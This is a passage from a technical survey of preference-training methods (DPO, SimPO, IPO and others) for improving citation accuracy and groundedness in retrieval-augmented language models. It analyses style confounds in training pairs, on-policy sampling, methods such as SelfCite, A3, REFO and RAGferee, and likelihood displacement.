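A pair can also teach an unintended difference. In Trust-Align, GPT-4 wrote many of the chosen responses and Llama-2-7B wrote the rejected ones. In PA-RAG's informativeness and robustness pairs, the chosen responses come from ChatGPT and the rejected ones from Llama-2-7B. If the two models differ in sentence length, phrasing or punctuation, a reader could often guess which response was chosen without looking at the documents, and the model in training can use the same cues.

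DPO does not correct for this, because every token that differs between the two responses contributes to the margin. Suppose β is 0.5, the value Song and colleagues used, and the model has learned to favour GPT-4's wording. If wording alone creates a difference of 8 between the log-ratios, the margin is 4. The pair's weight is then σ(−4), or about 0.018, which is more than 96% below its value of 0.5 at the start of training. The model may still be more likely to produce the wrong citation, but the pair now has little influence on training.

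The confound is easiest to see in work on a related task. *SciRGC* (Li and Chen, 2025) trains a model to write the sentences in which a scientific article refers to earlier work. In every preference pair, the chosen sentence was written by people and the rejected one by the fine-tuned model, even if the model's sentence describes the earlier work more accurately. Li and Chen want their model to sound more like a human academic, so the shortcut of learning to imitate human writing partly serves their goal, but it is a distraction for a developer who wants groundedness.

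The problem is probably milder in Trust-Align and PA-RAG than their choice of models suggests. Before collecting Llama-2-7B's mistakes, both fine-tuned it on answers made in the same way as the chosen responses, which should have brought its style closer to theirs. Trust-Align also uses the same fixed apology as the chosen response when the documents lack the answer and as the rejected response when they contain it. The wording of a refusal therefore doesn't reveal whether it is the chosen response, and the model has to consult the documents to tell.

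A developer could test how much of the shortcut remains by removing the documents and citations and training a small classifier to guess which response is the chosen one. If the classifier did much better than chance, style or length would be enough to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. Neither Song and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report such a test.

For comparison, Song and colleagues built a second set of preference pairs with GPT-4 as a critic. GPT-4 received a response together with the correct answers and the documents that support them. It corrected mistakes and added missing answers with as few changes as possible, then judged whether each document supported each statement and corrected the citations. The corrected response keeps most of the original wording, so a model can hardly use style to tell which response is preferred.

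The critic's pairs produced a slightly worse model than Trust-Align's pairs did. They should have produced a better one if Trust-Align's pairs had taught mainly style. Llama-2-7B reached a Trust-Score of 66.22 on ASQA with the critic's pairs and 67.51 with Trust-Align's. The difference was 1.77 points on QAMPARI and 4.12 on ELI5.

That is some reassurance, but the comparison changed both the wording and the judge of the citations. GPT-4 judged citations for the critic's pairs, whereas Trust-Align used TRUE, which also scored the finished models. On ASQA, the model trained on the critic's pairs scored higher on answer correctness (54.91 against 52.48) and was behind overall only because it scored lower on refusals and especially on citations (78.47 against 83.94). Using TRUE both to build Trust-Align's pairs and to score the models could explain much of that gap. It explains less on ELI5,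 where the model trained on the critic's pairs also scored lower on answer correctness.

When the same model writes both the preferred and rejected responses, as in APO, their source no longer distinguishes them, but other superficial differences can remain. For example, deliberately dropping a point from a sentence usually makes it shorter, so a model trained on such pairs can learn to prefer longer text. Deliberate mistakes may also differ from those a model makes naturally. PA-RAG and Trust-Align use natural mistakes, but these come from Llama-2-7B, and both methods also use them to train other models, including Llama-3-8B. A newer model may rarely make those mistakes and may make others that the pairs don't cover. This is the main argument for sampling responses from the model being trained.

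## Building preference pairs from a model's own samples

The three pipelines above either told a model to make mistakes or collected them from Llama-2-7B. A developer can instead take both sides of a pair from the model in training, by sampling several responses to the same input, scoring them, and pairing a good one with a bad one. Researchers call this on-policy data because "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts samples from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. Judging new samples throughout training is expensive, so many developers sample one batch before training starts, even though it becomes less representative of the model's responses as the model changes.

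Building preference pairs from a model's own samples is common outside RAG. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt, scoring them with another model, and pairing the best with the worst. For general helpfulness, the developers kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. For a research agent, *OffSeeker* (2026) paired each of the two best attempts at each task with each of the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs in total.

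The DPO loss gives one reason to prefer a model's own samples. A pair has less influence on training as its margin grows, and the margin can become large while a chosen response from another model is still improbable. Suppose the reference model is $e^{60}$ times more likely to write its usual answer than the chosen response. If training makes the chosen response $e^{40}$ times more probable and leaves the rejected response unchanged, then with β = 0.1 the pair has little influence left, but the usual answer is still $e^{20}$ times more likely than the chosen response.

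*P²-DPO* (2026), which trains models that read images, makes the stronger claim that the gradient vanishes if the reference model would almost never write the chosen response. That can't be true at the start of training, when the model being trained is identical to the reference model and all pairs have the same weight. A model's own samples still help because they start out more probable. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared responses to 2,000 prompts and found that every model tested tended to give its own responses a higher probability than responses from other sources.

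### SelfCite: ten citation lists for one statement

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to citations alone. It started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about long documents and cite individual numbered sentences. The model writes a response, then samples ten alternative citation lists for each statement, at a higher temperature for variety. Many are still duplicates, and on the test questions an average of 4.8 different lists remained.

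The model itself scores each list, by how probable it finds the statement when it sees different parts of the document. If $C$ is the whole document, $E$ the cited sentences and $s$ the statement, the score is

$$\log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E).$$

A list scores well if the cited sentences alone make the statement probable and the rest of the document does not. In the Eiffel Tower example, suppose "The tower is 324 metres tall" has a probability of 0.5 whenever document B is present and 0.01 otherwise. Citing B scores log 50, or about 3.9, and citing C scores −3.9. But citing both also scores 3.9, because adding C changes neither probability. The score therefore detects missing evidence well but useless citations poorly. To limit this problem, Chuang and colleagues exclude lists that cite more than 384 tokens, unless they cite only one sentence.

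For each response, the pipeline replaces every citation list with the highest-scoring one and leaves the statements unchanged. The new version is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one, so only the citations distinguish them. Chuang and colleagues made pairs from 2,000 documents and questions and trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that saves memory by not using a reference model.

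On LongBench-Cite, a set of five long-document tasks where GPT-4o judges the citations, average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and answer correctness hardly changed (69.6 before, 69.8 after). Since the pairs were built using the model's own probabilities and GPT-4o scored the citations, the gain can't come from learning the quirks of a checker used for both.

Another test, on HotpotQA, one of the five tasks, compared ways of choosing among the same sampled lists without any training. LongCite-8B's original lists had an F1 of 64.1. Choosing the most probable list lowered F1 to 63.4, and choosing the longest raised it to 65.1 but lowered precision. Choosing by the SelfCite score raised F1 to 68.8 and improved both recall and precision. The score therefore adds information that a list's probability and length don't provide.

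Chuang and colleagues describe this stage as needing no annotations. That is nearly true, but they used the annotated citations to decide which parts of overlong documents to cut. The starting model had also learned to cite from 45,000 examples labelled with the help of commercial models. When they replaced those with about 11,000 automatically labelled examples, the average F1 was 65.7 before preference training and 69.9 after, still below LongCite-8B's score before preference training.

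### Length balancing and shifted citations

The best-scoring citation lists were slightly longer than the originals, so a model could learn to cite more sentences instead of better ones. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues made each rejected list cite as many sentences as the chosen one, either by adding random citations to nearby sentences or by removing citations at random.

They also tried pairs that required no scoring. They randomly moved the citations in a response by 3 to 10 sentences and trained the model to prefer the unmoved version. The table gives HotpotQA scores and, in the last column, the average citation length over all five tasks.

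| Training pairs | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LongCite-8B) | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Best list over original, lengths balanced | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| Best list over original, lengths not balanced | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| Original over shifted | 40.5 | 50.5 | 41.6 | 88.8 |
| Best list over shifted | 42.6 | 50.7 | 42.3 | 79.7 |

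Without balancing, the model's citations became almost twice as long and its precision fell by 15 points, which left it worse than before training. Even with balancing, citations grew by about a quarter.

Randomly shifted citations did far more damage. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between those citations and the errors the model makes on its own. In one of their examples, a statement about privacy law drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report, but the model cited 303, 305 and 306. It missed one relevant sentence and included an irrelevant neighbor. Correcting that error requires judging which of several related sentences matter. A random shift usually makes the whole list wrong, which is much easier to recognize.

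However, a mismatch could explain why the model learned nothing useful, but it is a weaker explanation for a loss of more than 20 points. Some of the labels may have been wrong. For example, moving the correct citation of sentences 302 and 303 forward by three gives 305 and 306, but 306 is also needed to support the statement, so training would push the model away from a correct citation. Training without a reference model may also have let the model drift further. Chuang and colleagues did not test either possibility, but they did rule out weak chosen responses as the main cause, since using the best lists as the chosen responses barely helped.

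Artificial errors are not always harmful. Length balancing, for example, puts random nearby citations into rejected responses, but those pairs also contain real differences identified by scoring. When a rejected response is made by shifting citations, the artificial error is the only difference the model can learn from.

Training on inserted errors may not work even when they closely match a model's natural errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted errors into worked multiplications that covered nearly all the mistakes the model made by itself, but the model did not learn to correct itself. That study trained the model on worked solutions instead of preference pairs, so it is only indirect evidence about citations.

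Chuang and colleagues also repeated the procedure three times, each time sampling from the latest model on 2,000 new examples. The first round brought the largest gain, and the later rounds added to it. Within each round, the data still became outdated as the model changed, so the team suggested that reinforcement learning with continual sampling might do better.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, have since used a similar score in that way with two Qwen3 models. Their reward is the drop in a response's log probability when the most important supporting document is removed. It also favors longer responses, which have more tokens over which to add up a drop, so they divide it by the square root of the number of tokens. They then multiply it by a score for correctness, because a response can rely faithfully on a document that is wrong. On a test designed to exclude parametric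 knowledge, models trained with the new reward beat their counterparts by more than 3 points. Unlike SelfCite, the method needs labels showing which documents support the answer.

### A3: random edits that helped

Random edits have worked in *A3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which generates data for both SFT and DPO without human annotators, though the samples do not come from the model being trained. Wang, Zhang and colleagues group Wikipedia passages about related subjects and have GPT-4 write a question and a cited answer for each of 31,823 groups. If a group has only one passage, GPT-4 summarizes it first, then writes a question that the summary answers. The pipeline keeps only answers with a citation F1 of at least 0.9, measured by TRUE, which leaves 13,225. It then adds random passages to the input, so that the model must learn to ignore them.

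These answers are both the SFT data and the chosen responses for DPO. The pipeline makes rejected responses in four ways: it adds random citations, removes correct ones, replaces correct ones with random ones, or has a language model answer the question from irrelevant passages alone. In one pair, the rejected answer about a 1943 naval battle omits the citation to a relevant passage and cites one about London rugby teams.

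The next table gives citation recall and then precision. The Llama-3.1 model also trained on 1,275 examples made from scientific papers.

| Model | ASQA, SFT | ASQA, then DPO | ELI5, SFT | ELI5, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.6 / 71.4 | 80.7 / 76.1 | 33.6 / 33.9 | 44.7 / 46.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 79.9 / 79.6 | 82.3 / 82.5 | 41.6 / 41.3 | 42.0 / 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.8 / 75.6 | 84.4 / 87.0 | 37.6 / 36.9 | 60.7 / 68.9 |
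| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.5 / 80.6 | 84.1 / 83.9 | 42.8 / 41.0 | 50.3 / 52.9 |

DPO improved every citation score, but by very different amounts. Mistral-7B's citation score on ELI5 rose sharply, but the share of expected claims its answers contained fell from 8.6% to 6.0%. TRUE did both the filtering and the scoring, and the filter missed some errors. Three students who read 100 examples from the dataset judged only 78% to have sufficient support.

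The most likely reason that random edits helped in A3 but did such harm in SelfCite is that A3's model had far fewer things to cite. With a handful of passages, some of them irrelevant, adding, dropping or swapping a citation produces the same errors that Llama-2-7B made on its own in the work of Wu, Song and their colleagues. With hundreds of sentences, a random edit will seldom match a natural error. But A3 also differed from SelfCite in other ways: it used DPO with a reference model, its chosen answers came from GPT-4 and had passed a filter, and one of its four edits changed the content as well as the citations. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time.

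### REFO: comparing a model with its earlier self

The next method builds pairs for groundedness rather than citations. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, have a model answer questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries with documents. Training runs for five rounds of 1,000 questions each, and every round has two steps:

1. The model answers each question once with the document and once without it. The answer written with the document is the chosen response.
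2. The newly trained model and its predecessor both answer with the document. The newer model's answer is the chosen response. This step can run twice, but stops early if the model no longer improves.

A separate model that detects unsupported text scores both answers. The pipeline keeps a pair only if the chosen answer scores higher by a minimum margin, which rises over the rounds from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first step and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. If the older model's answer is clearly better, the pipeline discards the pair instead of reversing it, so the preference data leaves out cases where training has made the model worse.

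The rejected answer in a pair may be off-policy, even though both answers come from the same line of models. In the first step, the model writes the rejected answer without the document, but DPO trains on it as if the model had seen the document. The model might never have written that answer with the document present. The contrast between the two answers may also be too easy, since any answer that ignores the document can serve as the rejected one.

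Developers can make subtler ungrounded answers by mixing the predictions of a model that sees the retrieved passages with those of one that does not. *RAC* (2026) does this to train a search assistant to ask clarifying questions. Depending on the mix, the questions range from grounded to ignoring the passages entirely, so the developer can choose how subtle the errors are. The technique comes from SCOPE, which did poorly when the REFO team used it with their own training data. On NQ-Swap, where the documents contain altered answers, it lowered Mistral-7B's score from 67.8% to 49.6%. However, this was not SCOPE's usual setting, because it normally uses training data chosen for each task.

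The benefit of self-generated pairs depended heavily on the model. REFO raised Llama-3-8B's score on NQ-Swap from 73.5% to 90.1%, compared with 82.8% for Context-DPO, an earlier method that uses ready-made pairs. On the hardest part of ConFiQA, where documents contradict several remembered facts at once, REFO raised Llama's score from 33.7% to 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's score there rose only from 40.2% to 43.2%, below the 47.0% it reached with Context-DPO.

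Removing the second step slowed Llama's and Mistral's progress and lowered their final performance. Removing the scorer as well hurt Llama and Qwen but not Mistral. Wang, Tang and colleagues suspect Mistral's early answers were so poor that the filter left too few pairs.

### RAGferee: a reward model for ranking samples

The usefulness of sampling depends on the score used to rank the samples, and a reward model trained on general preferences may be a bad judge of groundedness. *PRO-Step* (2026) sampled up to 128 attempts per question from Qwen2.5-7B and used reward models built for mathematics or general reasoning to pick the best. The chosen answers got worse as the number of attempts grew, and they were often worse than the answer most attempts agreed on. A larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that a faulty scorer rates highly. Results with a scorer trained for RAG improved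 as the pool grew, but in that test *PRO-Step* used the scores to weight a vote instead of picking a single answer.

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) built a small dataset to train such scorers. They selected 50,000 MS MARCO questions that vary in subject and difficulty, including 5,000 that the supplied documents can't answer. Many of these are hard to recognize because the documents cover the right subject and lack only the passage with the answer. Models from seven families answered the questions, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled each answer.

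For an answerable question, the chosen response is relevant and supported by the documents, and the rejected one is irrelevant or unsupported. For an unanswerable question, the chosen response declines to answer and the rejected one tries to answer. Coman and colleagues balanced how often each model's responses were chosen and rejected, so that a model's style would not reveal the label. The resulting dataset has 5,000 pairs, 4,000 of them for training.

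Coman and colleagues trained the RAGferee reward models, which have 7 to 24 billion parameters. On ContextualJudgeBench, where a scorer must rate the better of two responses higher, the largest was right 75.2% of the time. The best comparable existing model, with 27 billion parameters and 80,000 general training pairs, reached 59.7%. RAGferee's models beat that with only 1,000 pairs. When the documents were left out of training, the largest model's accuracy fell to 56.9%, so it was using the documents and not just recognizing good style.

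The order reversed on a second benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, where RAGferee's largest model scored 61.5% and the 27-billion-parameter rival 74.1%. Coman and colleagues argue that this benchmark mostly tests general preferences, because removing the documents lowered the rival's score by only about 4 points and raised their own model's by more than 6. They are probably right, but the benchmark also covers citation and reasoning across several documents, which RAGferee's labels do not. A developer who wants to rank citations would need pairs that differ in their citations.

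Using a general language model to choose the preferred answer is risky. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that people comparing scientific answers preferred fewer but more diverse citations. Some of the language models' preferences about citations were stronger than people's, even though the models could not see the sources.

Coman and colleagues left open whether their reward models would help to train a model that writes answers. In an experiment in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter grader that agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.9% of the time supplied the reward for an 8-billion-parameter model. The 200-step run needed about 300,000 grading calls, which gives an idea of how much computation such training takes. According to the paper, the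 rising reward only shows that the model is fitting its grader, so evidence of better grounding has to come from an independent judge.

### When own samples are worth the cost

Direct comparisons between training on a model's own responses and training on another model's are still rare and mostly come from other tasks. *CroCo* (2026) compares the two for training across languages, using the same DPO pipeline on EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, when trained on those of a smaller model.

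Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found the opposite for context faithfulness. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on 4,500 ready-made pairs and, separately, with five versions of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They then measured how often the models' answers followed a document that contradicted facts the models had already learned. DPO raised this rate by 8.7 percentage points, while the GRPO versions raised it by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

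This comparison does not isolate the effect of where the samples came from, because the training questions, rewards and amount of data also differed. Sampling from the model does not help much if the reward measures the wrong thing. Four of the five GRPO versions trained on questions without conflict, and they improved at what they were rewarded for, mainly giving the right answer. A further experiment made answers that follow the document more common among the samples before GRPO began, but GRPO still added almost nothing.

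Ready-made or edited pairs are therefore a sensible first choice when the desired behavior is easy to specify and there are only a few ways to get it wrong. Following a document rather than memory and choosing among five passages both fit this description. The model's own samples are more worthwhile when errors are subtle and hard to imitate, as with citations to single sentences in a long report, and when a good score takes little computation. SelfCite's score needs two probability calculations per list, or about ten per statement after duplicates are removed, and no outside model.

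A developer can check this in advance by sampling responses to a few hundred questions and counting the errors. If a model makes a certain mistake 5% of the time and the samples are independent, ten samples will include it for only about 40% of questions. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a study of reasoning about audio, preferred synthetic errors partly because a model's own mistakes were hard to collect in quantity and limited in variety. If a model never produces a correct citation, GPT-4 or a program has to write the chosen response.

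If edits are necessary, the errors they introduce should be hard to spot. *SeaPO* (2025) found that inserted errors generally helped preference training, except when they made the response almost entirely wrong. In code completion, *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found that the most useful errors were those that some judges missed and others caught.

Sampled mistakes and edited answers can also be combined. For a task of extracting shared and conflicting facts from two texts, *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) first looks for a suitable mistake by a weaker model, and discards any whose length differs too much from that of the correct answer. If it finds none, it introduces an error into the correct answer with as small an edit as possible. The same order would suit citations, using natural errors from the model in training where they exist and small edits for errors too rare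 to sample.

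## Choosing the loss, the order of stages and the amount of data

Once the pairs are ready, a developer has to decide how much text each comparison should cover, which loss to minimize, which pairs to use first and when to stop. Researchers have tested most of these choices for citations only once or twice, on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so small differences between the options mean little.

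### Comparing statements instead of whole responses

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a response made up of the statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is the product of the probabilities of its statements, each given the ones before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its statements. Write $\rho(s_i)$ for the log-ratio of statement $i$ given everything before it. If both responses have $n$ statements, ordinary DPO adds up all the differences and then computes one loss:

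$$-\log \sigma\Big( \beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\rho(s_i^w) - \rho(s_i^l)\big] \Big).$$

A statement-level loss treats each pair of statements as a separate comparison and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\rho(s_i^w) - \rho(s_i^l)] \big).$$

When the two statements continue the same unfinished response, as in APO, the log-ratio of the preceding text is the same on both sides and cancels.

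The statement-level loss weights each pair of statements separately, whereas ordinary DPO gives the whole pair of responses one weight. Suppose each response has three statements and β is 0.1. Training has already opened a gap of 40 between the log-ratios of the first statements, but no gap between the second or third. The total margin is 4, so ordinary DPO gives the whole pair a weight of only 0.018, and learning almost stops for all three statements. The statement-level loss gives that low weight only to the first comparison and leaves the other two at 0.5.

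On ASQA, Li and colleagues raised the citation F1 of Llama-2-13B from 63.5 to 67.1 by training on whole responses, and to 71.2 by training on statements. The share of expected short answers rose from 36.6% to 38.9% and 40.5%. That supports the statement-level loss, but the published formula leaves out the −log σ, and so doesn't settle whether the averaging happens before or after that step. If it happens before, the result is ordinary DPO with β divided by the number of statements, and some of the gain could come from the weaker penalty. A run on whole responses with a smaller β would separate the two explanations. (The derivation in the paper also prints a sum of probabilities where the chain rule gives a product, although its last line is correct.)

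PA-RAG's citation pairs use an even smaller unit, the citation alone.

### IPO, SLiC, KTO and SimPO

Li and colleagues also trained on their pairs with three other losses:

- IPO minimizes the squared difference between the gap $\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$ and a fixed target, so too large a gap counts as an error. With IPO's own parameter at 0.1, the target is 5. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling however large the gap becomes.
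- SLiC ignores a pair once the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin.
- KTO needs no pairs. It labels each response good or bad and compares its log-ratio with a baseline estimated from other examples.

On ASQA, the statement-level version of DPO reached a citation F1 of 71.2, compared with 70.9 for IPO, 70.8 for SLiC and 70.5 for KTO. The choice among these losses changed the result by less than one point, while preference training as a whole added at least 7. IPO had no clear advantage, although its inventors designed it for judges that always return the same verdict, as an attribution checker does. On ELI5, it was slightly ahead of statement-level DPO, at 25.6 against 25.2.

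Chuang and colleagues chose SimPO for SelfCite to save memory. SimPO replaces the log-ratio with the average log probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin γ:

$$-\log \sigma\Big( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \Big).$$

This formula has no reference model. A frozen copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which matters when inputs run to 25,600 tokens and each GPU can hold only one example at a time. A developer who wants to keep the reference model can avoid most of that memory use by computing and storing its log probabilities in one pass before training, since they never change. Chuang and colleagues did not compare SimPO with DPO, so how dropping the reference model affects citations is unknown.

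### Informativeness before robustness

PA-RAG trains on its three groups of pairs one after another. The first group, for informativeness, teaches the model to use all the useful documents, and the second, for robustness, teaches it to do so when useless ones are present. Wu and colleagues tested other arrangements of these two groups on Llama-2-7B. The table gives the percentage of expected short answers that appear in the responses.

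| Preference training after SFT | ASQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.98 | 42.76 | 54.59 | 68.51 |
| Informativeness only | 43.95 | 47.75 | 60.11 | 71.61 |
| Robustness only | 25.91 | 32.23 | 52.52 | 37.52 |
| Both, mixed together | 33.72 | 37.84 | 61.43 | 45.66 |
| Robustness, then informativeness | 44.74 | 47.09 | 61.78 | 71.28 |
| Informativeness, then robustness | 46.37 | 48.03 | 62.99 | 72.36 |

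Wu and colleagues conclude that the model has to learn to use documents before it learns to ignore some of them. Otherwise, they suggest, it doesn't learn to ignore only the irrelevant documents, and it ignores most of the documents it is given. They compare this order to a school curriculum.

Their results are stronger evidence for separating the stages than for any particular order. Reversing the order lowered scores by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, whereas mixing the groups lowered the TriviaQA score by almost 27 points. Mixing did little harm on Natural Questions, which supplied about 89% of the pairs, so it mainly affected questions from other sources.

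The curriculum explanation also does not account for why training on the robustness pairs alone made the model's answers less complete than before. In every pair, the chosen response contains all the expected short answers and the rejected one is incomplete. One possible explanation is that the rejected responses became less probable without the chosen ones becoming more probable. Wu and colleagues do not report those probabilities, which would help test this.

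The experiment kept the citation stage last throughout, so there is no evidence that it has to come last. A practical reason to put it there is that a model that has finished the other stages can generate examples of the citation errors it still makes. Wu and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the first two stages and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for citations. They acknowledge that finding good settings for SFT and three further stages is cumbersome.

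In *Towards AI Search Paradigm*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe a Baidu search system that follows the same order and uses GPT-4o to write the chosen responses. They warn that changing the order can hurt performance, but they add no new experiment to test this. Several of them also worked on PA-RAG, so their choice of order is not independent support for it.

### More pairs can make citations worse

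SelfCite provides the clearest results on the amount of data. Chuang and colleagues trained LongCite-8B for one pass over 1,000 to 8,000 examples and reported scores on HotpotQA.

| Examples | Citation recall | Citation precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 1,000 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 65.7 | 90.1 |
| 2,000 | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 4,000 | 68.5 | 80.4 | 70.3 | 134.1 |
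| 8,000 | 63.6 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

With 8,000 examples, the gain in F1 was almost gone and the citations were more than twice their original length. The citations had grown at every step, including those that improved F1, even though Chuang and colleagues had balanced the number of cited sentences in each pair. A small remaining preference for longer citations may have built up during training.

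Chuang and colleagues blame the fixed batch of samples and the missing reference model, which together let the model drift away from the data. When they repeatedly drew fresh samples, the scores were still improving after 6,000 examples in total, which fits this explanation. But a larger dataset also meant more training steps, so the table can't separate the effects of more data and longer training. Training four times on the same 2,000 examples would help distinguish them.

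The best number of pairs varies by project. *Trust-Align* did about as well on ASQA with half of its 19,000 pairs. Li and colleagues used 95,263 pairs, but each covers only a sentence, and they trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) trained five Llama and Mistral models on only 1,206 human comparisons. The models' agreement with people's citation preferences rose by 5.76% on average, and by 11.8% for the smallest, which has a billion parameters.

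### Why a falling loss can mislead

A developer can't tell from the DPO loss alone when to stop training, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same loss as +2 and −3, but in the first case the chosen response is only about a seventh as probable as it was before training, and the rejected one about a thousandth. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must have become more probable.

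Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for example because they say the same thing in other words. They call it catastrophic if much worse responses gain probability.

They first produced it in a very simple setting, using DPO to train a model on one prompt that asked it to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely. These figures are averages over ten prompts. IPO produced similar results, as its formula would suggest. Its target is also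 a gap between log-ratios, so log-ratios of −2 and −7 meet a target of 5 as exactly as +2 and −3 do.

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses per request and labeled the refusal as preferred whenever only one response refused, but for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

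Their mathematical analysis traces the effect to similarity between the two responses inside the model. Before each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Let $h_w$ be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and $h_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The researchers score a pair by

$$h_w \cdot h_l - h_w \cdot h_w,$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. They checked this by training models on groups of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset. The groups with higher scores consistently had worse displacement.

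Limits on probability also explain why training relies so much on the rejected response. If a chosen response starts with a probability of 0.5, its log-ratio can never exceed log 2 (about 0.69), because no probability exceeds one. But the log-ratio of a rejected response can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can therefore reduce the loss whatever happens to the chosen response.

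Displacement may appear only later in training. In *3D-Properties* (2024) and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen responses became more probable early in training and less probable later. SelfCite's scores also rose and then fell, but without the probabilities of its chosen responses, this doesn't show that displacement was the cause. *3D-Properties* found that displacement was milder when both responses came from the model being trained, which is another argument for on-policy data.

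### Pairs that differ only in a citation mark

Citation pairs can be almost identical, so this research suggests they are risky. Pal and colleagues showed in 2024, in controlled settings, that pairs that differ by only a few tokens can cause displacement. But Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits predicted displacement poorly on ordinary preference data, where most groups of pairs made the chosen response more probable whether the edits were few or many.

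Their own score is close to zero for two responses that differ in one citation mark, because the two sums of embeddings are nearly equal. A pair of unrelated responses of equal length would typically score lower, but a pair whose rejected response is much longer can score far higher, so nearly identical responses are not the worst case in general.

The single-token experiments more closely match the case of a citation mark. Suppose the model has just written "Workers repaint the tower about every seven years", and the pair has C as the preferred mark and B as the rejected one.

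| Next step | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Cite C (correct) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Cite B (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Cite A (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Cite nothing | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With β = 0.1, the loss for this invented example falls from 0.693 to 0.552. The model has learned to avoid B, but it is now most likely to cite nothing. Raising the probability of C to one would have added only 0.07 to the margin, so the loss on this pair can fall much further only if B becomes less likely.

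Displacement is also more likely to do harm in grounded answers than in open-ended writing, where a request can have many good responses. Razin and colleagues note that in mathematics, where few responses are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic. Much the same is true of a statement that only one of five documents supports.

DPO can also make the text after a citation less probable. Identical words in the two responses cancel before the first difference but not after it, because they then follow different citations. Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.9 after the correct citation and 0.6 after the wrong one. The push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability, so DPO pushes the word up with a strength of 0.1 in the chosen response and down with a strength of 0.4 in the rejected one. If both pushes act on the same parameters, the word becomes less probable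 in both responses. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives general conditions for this effect. PA-RAG's citation pairs avoid it because they end at the citation, but it can occur with SelfCite's pairs because they contain whole responses.

Both methods improved citations, so displacement was either small or mostly harmless at the settings used. Neither paper reports how the probability of the correct citations changed.

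D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide further evidence for similar pairs in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They had GPT-4 Turbo improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses with as few changes as possible. Of four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, the one pairing each response with its revision produced the best model. But a response and its revision still differed by 1,108 character edits on average, so the result is weak evidence about pairs that differ by a single digit.

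### Keeping the chosen response probable

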